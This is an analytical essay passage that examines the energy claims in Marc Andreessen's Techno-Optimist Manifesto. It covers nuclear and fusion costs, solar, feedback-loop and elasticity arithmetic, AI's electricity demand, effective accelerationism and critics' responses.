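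A South Korean company built four large reactors in the United Arab Emirates for somewhere between $24 billion and $32 billion, about a third of Vogtle's price per gigawatt. They entered service between 2021 and 2024. A former senior NRC official set up the Emirati regulator, and the NRC certified a version of the same design in 2019. Cheap labor helped, but so did a crew that had just built similar reactors in South Korea. Strict safety review seems compatible with much lower costs when the same people keep building the same plant.

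At Vogtle's price, 1,000 GW of reactors would cost nearly $16 trillion, about half of what the American economy produces in a year. At the Emirati price, they would cost around $5 trillion, which a rich country could spread over a few decades. Those reactors would provide almost as much primary energy as the United States uses today. Andreessen's larger goal of raising the world's energy use a thousandfold would take about 7 million reactors of that size, and the world has a little over 400 now.

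American policy has moved strongly in his direction. In May 2025, President Trump set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 GW to 400 GW by 2050, with 10 large reactors under construction by 2030. He also ordered the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months, the same limit Nixon requested 52 years earlier. No large reactor was under construction in the United States at the time, while China was building about 30. That October, the government and Westinghouse's owners announced a partnership to build at least $80 billion of new reactors. These are targets and agreements, and in the 1970s utilities quickly canceled even firm orders.

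### Fusion

Andreessen's second silver bullet is fusion. In his April 1973 message, Nixon reported that AEC scientists expected to show the feasibility of fusion in the laboratory "in the near future", and that some thought laser fusion might need only several years. The demonstration took until December 2022, when researchers at the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy equaled roughly 1 percent of the electricity used. A power plant would need a far higher return and would have to repeat the shot several times a second.

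Private companies are trying several other designs. Helion has promised to deliver electricity in 2028, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems in the early 2030s. Nobody knows what their power will cost. A fusion plant would have no risk of a runaway chain reaction and would leave less long-lived waste than fission. But it would still be complicated and expensive to build, the same problems that have hurt fission.

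Andreessen's prediction that fusion will meet the same resistance as fission has so far been wrong. In April 2023, six months before the manifesto, the NRC's commissioners voted unanimously to regulate fusion machines under the rules for radioactive byproduct material, which also cover particle accelerators, instead of the much stricter rules for fission reactors. This was the light regulation Andreessen wanted, and Congress wrote it into law in July 2024. Opposition could still grow once companies propose plants near towns.

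### Solar power and Bradley's reading

Solar power is the biggest omission from Andreessen's energy plan. In 1973, Nixon proposed tripling federal solar research to $12 million, a tiny fraction of the money for breeder reactors. In June 2025, the investment bank Lazard estimated that electricity from a new American solar farm costs $38 to $78 per megawatt-hour without subsidies, or $50 to $131 with batteries. Its estimate for a new nuclear plant was $141 to $220, based largely on the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

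The gap in construction is even wider. The world installed about 600 GW of solar panels in 2024 and connected about 7 GW of new reactors. Panels produce perhaps 15 percent of their rated power on average, because of night and clouds, while reactors produce 80 to 90 percent. Even so, the new panels will generate more than ten times as much electricity as the new reactors. The United States alone added about 30 GW of large solar farms and 10 GW of batteries that year.

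Nuclear power still has one real advantage over solar, its steady output, which Lazard's figures understate. The batteries in such estimates typically run for four hours, long enough to carry solar power into the evening but not through a dark, windless week in January. The last part of a clean electricity supply is the most expensive to build from solar power alone, so steady reactors are worth more there than their price per megawatt-hour suggests. That is a good reason to build some reactors, but it does not make fission a "silver bullet". Andreessen believes that markets find the best technology, so he should at least explain why investors have put so much more money into solar panels.

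Some readers welcomed the omission. Four days after the manifesto appeared, Robert Bradley, who runs a free-market energy blog, reprinted its energy section under the title *“The Techno-Optimist Manifesto” (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)* (2023). He greeted Andreessen as a new critic of "climate alarmism and forced energy transformation". When a member of an online group for climate professionals objected to the essay, Bradley replied that the way forward was to use dense energy and protect the landscape from wind and solar farms. He called carbon dioxide a "false pollutant" and climate policy futile.

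Bradley can find some support in the manifesto, where Andreessen lists "sustainability" and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals among the names of a campaign against technology. But Andreessen also praises fission for its zero emissions and boasts of lower carbon emissions per person, which would be odd if he thought carbon dioxide was harmless. Bradley's view would also weaken the case for new reactors. If emissions do not matter, fission has to compete with natural gas on price, and in the United States power from a new reactor costs far more than power from gas.

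## Energy and AI as paired engines of growth

Andreessen expects artificial intelligence to give people a use for a thousand times more power. Without such a use, cheap reactors would not help his case. He proposes a feedback loop in which energy and intelligence both become "too cheap to meter" and physical goods become as cheap as pencils.

The phrase "too cheap to meter" comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in September 1954 that their children would have such electricity at home. Strauss also foresaw an end to famine and much longer lives. The nuclear industry's forecasts were far more cautious, and some historians think he had fusion in mind. Even unmetered electricity would not be free. A utility with no fuel costs could charge a flat monthly fee instead of metering, as broadband companies do, but the fee would still have to pay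 for the power plants and the wires. Delivery makes up roughly two-fifths of what Americans pay for electricity.

Free energy alone would make few goods nearly as cheap as pencils, because energy is a small part of what most goods cost. Wages are a much larger part, so the prediction depends mainly on cheap intelligence and on robots that can use it. Land would still be scarce, so a house in San Francisco would cost far more than a pencil even if machines built it for free.

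### When a feedback loop runs away

In a positive feedback loop, a rise in one thing causes a rise in another, which adds to the first. Many such loops fade out. Suppose that 10 percent more energy yields 6 percent more intelligence, and that each extra 1 percent of intelligence yields 0.5 percent more energy. The first 10 percent of energy comes back as another 3 percent, then 0.9 percent, then 0.27 percent. The loop gain, which is the size of each round relative to the one before, is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the rounds add up to:

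10% / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14%

If each 1 percent increase in intelligence instead yielded 2 percent more energy, the gain would be 1.2, and each round of growth would be larger than the last, rising from 10 percent to 12 percent to 14.4 percent and so on. Only a gain of at least 1 fits Andreessen's wish to drive both resources "to infinity".

For large changes, if something outside the loop multiplies energy use by *m*, the loop brings the total increase to a factor of *m*^(1/(1 − *g*)), where *g* is the gain. For energy use to grow a thousandfold, the outside increase would have to be 126-fold at a gain of 0.3, but only twofold at 0.9. The argument depends heavily on the gain, which Andreessen doesn't estimate. Nobody can measure it well, since intelligence has no agreed unit.

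A runaway loop can also be slow. If each round takes ten years because people have to build power plants, a gain of 1.2 turns growth of 10 percent in the first decade into 12 percent in the second. According to figures from Nachtrieb and Smith, world energy use has grown by about 24 percent a decade since 1964. The loop would not match that pace until its sixth decade.

### What extra energy adds to output

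Even if the loop fades, extra energy could make people much richer, provided output responds strongly to it. Economists measure this response by the output elasticity of energy, the percentage by which output rises when energy use rises by 1 percent. At an elasticity of 0.06, a thousandfold rise in energy multiplies output by 1,000^0.06, or about 1.5, the same increase the American economy would see in about two decades of 2 percent annual growth. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same rise in energy multiplies output by about 32.

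The low figure follows from a standard argument in growth economics. A firm keeps buying energy until the last dollar it spends adds only a dollar of output, so the elasticity should equal energy's share of costs, which is around 6 percent in the United States. The economist Edward Denison used this reasoning in the 1970s to argue that expensive oil explained little of the productivity slowdown.

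The physicist Reiner Kümmel and the researchers Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr defend values near 0.5. They argue that firms cannot mix their inputs freely, because a machine without fuel produces nothing, so energy contributes more than its price suggests. In *The Economic Growth Engine* (2009), Ayres and Warr tracked "useful work", the part of energy that becomes the motion, heat or light people want. They found it could account for much of the American growth that conventional models leave unexplained. But growth raises energy use, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Useful work also rises whenever an engineer builds a better engine, so the measure counts some technological progress as energy.

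Neither camp has data on a rise close to a thousandfold, and both figures assume that the elasticity stays the same throughout that rise. Bottlenecks make that unlikely. The last column of the table below shows a simple case in which energy again starts at 6 percent of costs, but workers and machines are poor substitutes for it. Output relative to today's is then 1/(0.06/*E* + 0.94), where *E* is energy use relative to today's.

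| Energy use | Output, elasticity 0.06 | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output with bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 90% | −13% | −68% | −35% |
| Doubled | +4% | +41% | +3% |
| × 1,000 | × 1.5 | × 32 | × 1.06 |

In an economy with bottlenecks, losing most of the energy supply would be ruinous, but increasing it a thousandfold would add only 6 percent to output, because people would run out of equipment to power. "Energy is life" can therefore be true without supporting Andreessen's target. In *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (2012), David Stern and Astrid Kander found a milder version of this pattern in 150 years of Swedish data. They concluded that extra energy drove much of Sweden's growth while energy was scarce, and mattered less once it was plentiful.

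Andreessen's best reply is that AI would remove the bottleneck by turning electricity into the work that people now do. Pay and benefits make up about half of American income, so if machines could do all of that work, an elasticity of 0.5 for the machines and their power together would be plausible. But the machines would account for most of that 0.5. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, and most of that pays for equipment that lasts perhaps five years. The electricity to run it at full power for a year would cost about $600 million at $70 per megawatt-hour. That is well under a tenth of the data center's yearly cost, so free power would make AI only slightly cheaper.

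Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects this to change. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he pairs the same two resources in nearly the same words as Andreessen and predicts that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Unlike Andreessen, he describes a mechanism, in which robots build more robots and data centers in some sense build more data centers, until the cost of intelligence falls close to the cost of electricity. Energy would then be the main expense, and a high elasticity would make sense. Altman also adds a condition, "good governance", that Andreessen leaves out of his loop. Like Andreessen, he has money at stake, having backed the fusion company Helion and the reactor company Oklo.

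### AI and electricity since 2025

So far, AI has improved much faster than its electricity supply has grown. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on tasks that mostly involve software are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

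The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that the world's data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030, a rate of growth that doubles use every five years. Data centers used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and AI's share was smaller because that total includes ordinary web services.

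The difference in pace suggests that much of AI's improvement comes from something other than more power, such as better algorithms and chips, although a tenfold longer task does not mean ten times the intelligence. A defender of the loop could answer that power use is growing faster at the frontier than industry totals show. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the power needed to train the largest models was doubling every year. Energy clearly matters to AI, but the first link in the loop is weaker than Andreessen implies.

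METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with the performance in everyday research that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

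The best evidence of a feedback loop in AI concerns AI speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, intelligence is already in something like the upward spiral that Andreessen described in 2023, although this loop doesn't require AI to produce any energy.

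Electricity has meanwhile become more expensive where data centers cluster. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The price was $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25, $270 for 2025–26 and $329 for 2026–27. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost of the 2025–26 auction, or 63 percent, to data centers, including ones not yet built. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his problem was no longer a shortage of chips, since he had some he could not plug in.

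This is the opposite of "too cheap to meter", but it need not last, because high prices attract builders, as Andreessen's own theory of markets predicts. In *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI* (Jaffee and Burja, 2026), the analyst Samo Burja calls AI a demand shock that will spread through energy, manufacturing and construction.

AI companies have also become nuclear power's best customers in decades. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had shut in 2019 and is now reopening. Google made a similar deal for the closed Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in October 2025. Meta announced agreements in January 2026 that could supply up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035, partly from new designs and partly from plants that already run. Buying an existing plant's output may save it from closing, but it doesn't add to the total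 supply, and companies that need power quickly often turn to gas turbines instead. The deals are good evidence that AI raises demand for energy, but Andreessen's loop also depends on AI raising the supply.

### What AI has done for energy supply

The measured results of applying AI to energy use and supply are useful but small. In 2016, Google's DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data center by up to 40 percent. At the company's average overhead, that would save less than 2 percent of a data center's electricity. In 2019, DeepMind reported that forecasting the output of 700 megawatts of wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their power by roughly 20 percent. The farms produced no more electricity, but the forecasts let Google promise deliveries in advance. In 2025, DeepMind used its AlphaEvolve system to find a better way of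 scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity.

The International Energy Agency sees a larger opportunity in the grid. It estimates that sensors and AI could let operators safely send up to 175 gigawatts more through existing power lines. This would increase transmission capacity, not generation.

Compared with these results, the earlier example's assumption of 0.5 percent more energy per 1 percent more intelligence seems high. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2016 and may yet help engineers design reactors or control a fusion plasma, so future gains could exceed past ones. But somebody still has to choose a site, gain the neighbors' support and manage thousands of workers, and these jobs require judgment, where AI is weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom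 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Effective accelerationism and the Kardashev scale

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, offers a grander reason to want more energy. Four pseudonymous writers launched the movement in a May 2022 newsletter, and Andreessen names two of them, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, among the manifesto's "patron saints". *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that @BasedBeffJezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon then discussed the account openly on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

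The e/acc argument begins with the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady outside source of energy tends to settle into arrangements that absorb and dissipate that energy well, which may be how life started. Verdon and his allies extend the idea to companies and civilizations, which in their view spread by capturing free energy, or energy that can do work. They want people to go along with this "will of the universe" by building smarter machines and using more power.

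They also appeal to a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which in simplified form compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse:

P(forward)/P(reverse) = e^(Σ/*k*)

Here Σ is the entropy the process produces and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to run backward, which is why nobody sees an egg unscramble. But the theorem does not rank possible futures, so it gives no reason to expect the one that uses the most energy. After Verdon debated the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* praised some of Verdon's questions but wished he would "not get too carried away with the physics metaphors".

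The movement measures progress on the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed it in 1964 while working out how far away astronomers could detect alien radio signals, and he sorted civilizations by whether they commanded the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Carl Sagan later made the scale continuous:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10

On Carl Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, *K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6)/10 with *P* in watts, today's 20 terawatts gives 0.73. A thousandfold rise gives 1.03, just past the threshold for a Type I, or planetary, civilization. Andreessen may have taken his thousandfold figure from this scale, but he doesn't mention it and may have just picked a round number.

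Even if physics did favor civilizations that use more energy, it would not follow that people should build one. People often resist what physics favors, as when they paint bridges to prevent rust. If growth were guaranteed, nobody would need a movement to bring it about, and if it is only likely, supporters of e/acc have to explain why it is good. They could answer that life and consciousness are good and that more energy allows more of both. That is a respectable view, but it depends on what people do with the energy rather than on thermodynamics. They could also argue that societies that hold back will lose to societies that do not. History offers some support for this, but it is a reason to keep up with rivals, not to aim for any particular level of energy use.

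Andreessen avoids most of these problems because he does not argue from physics. He writes that the techno-capital machine "works for us" and defends energy by its benefits to people. Like e/acc, though, he tends to treat energy use itself as a measure of success. Yet Verdon's own company, Extropic, designs chips meant to run AI on far less power. It said in October 2025 that in simulations its design used about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics chip on a simple image task. If such chips work at scale, intelligence could grow enormously without a matching rise in energy use, although cheaper computing might lead people to use much more of it.

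### Can anyone steer the loop?

In March 2026, Verdon debated Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on a podcast from Andreessen's firm. According to the episode's chapter list, they spent more than 20 minutes on thermodynamics and entropy before reaching their core disagreement (a16z crypto show, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, 2026). Verdon wanted to go faster, while Buterin argued for d/acc, his defensive or decentralized version of accelerationism, which accepts fast progress but warns that people could lose control of it. The firm rebroadcast the episode in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (a16z, 2026).

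Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that protect them and spread power, ahead of those that make harm easier. He gives open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air as examples in *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (Buterin, 2025), a Chinese translation of one of his essays.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the balance of power between them stays the same, but if they grow faster than exponentially, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. Andreessen's loop produces this faster growth when its gain is above 1, because each round adds a larger percentage than the last. The stronger the loop, the more it threatens the decentralization that Andreessen praises elsewhere in the manifesto. Verdon can reply that slowing down would also concentrate power, in the hands of whoever enforces the limits.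 Buterin's approach partly meets this objection, because it relies more on building defenses than on forbidding things.

### Growth in general and energy in particular

In Slow Boring's *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias criticizes reasoning from the true claim that technology has been good for humanity overall to the false one that every new technology is good. His counterexample is much more efficient fentanyl production. He had abandoned earlier drafts about the fallacy because he doubted that anyone believed it, but then Andreessen published the manifesto. Yglesias thinks Andreessen uses general enthusiasm for progress to avoid arguing about the specific risks of AI.

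Yglesias, who does not oppose nuclear power, blames activists of the 1970s for rules that made reactors uneconomical. He quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who compared giving society cheap, abundant energy to "giving an idiot child a machine gun", so some of the enemies Andreessen describes were real. But Yglesias adds that the existence of bad regulation does not mean the best amount of regulation is zero.

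The charge is slightly unfair to Andreessen, who admits that technology creates problems and says that more technology can solve them. A reader of Yglesias's post suggested a more modest version of the manifesto's position, in which activists and officials are the wrong people to decide which technologies to allow. However, the fallacy fits the energy argument well when applied to amounts of energy instead of inventions. Energy has done people immense good, but it does not follow that the next thousandfold increase will.

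James Pethokoukis, who interviewed Andreessen about the manifesto, thinks its critics misunderstand growth. Andreessen claims that technology raises productivity and that productivity raises incomes. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, published in Faster, Please!, Pethokoukis points out that this is textbook economics, which even the left-leaning economist Paul Krugman accepts. Pethokoukis also sees a role for government research, which the manifesto barely mentions.

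This is a sound defense of the manifesto's theory of growth, but it works against the energy target. To explain why technology matters, Pethokoukis quotes the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis on diminishing returns, the principle that each addition of capital or labor yields less than the one before if nothing else changes. The same reasoning applies to energy. A country that followed it would look for better uses for power and let those uses determine how much it needs.
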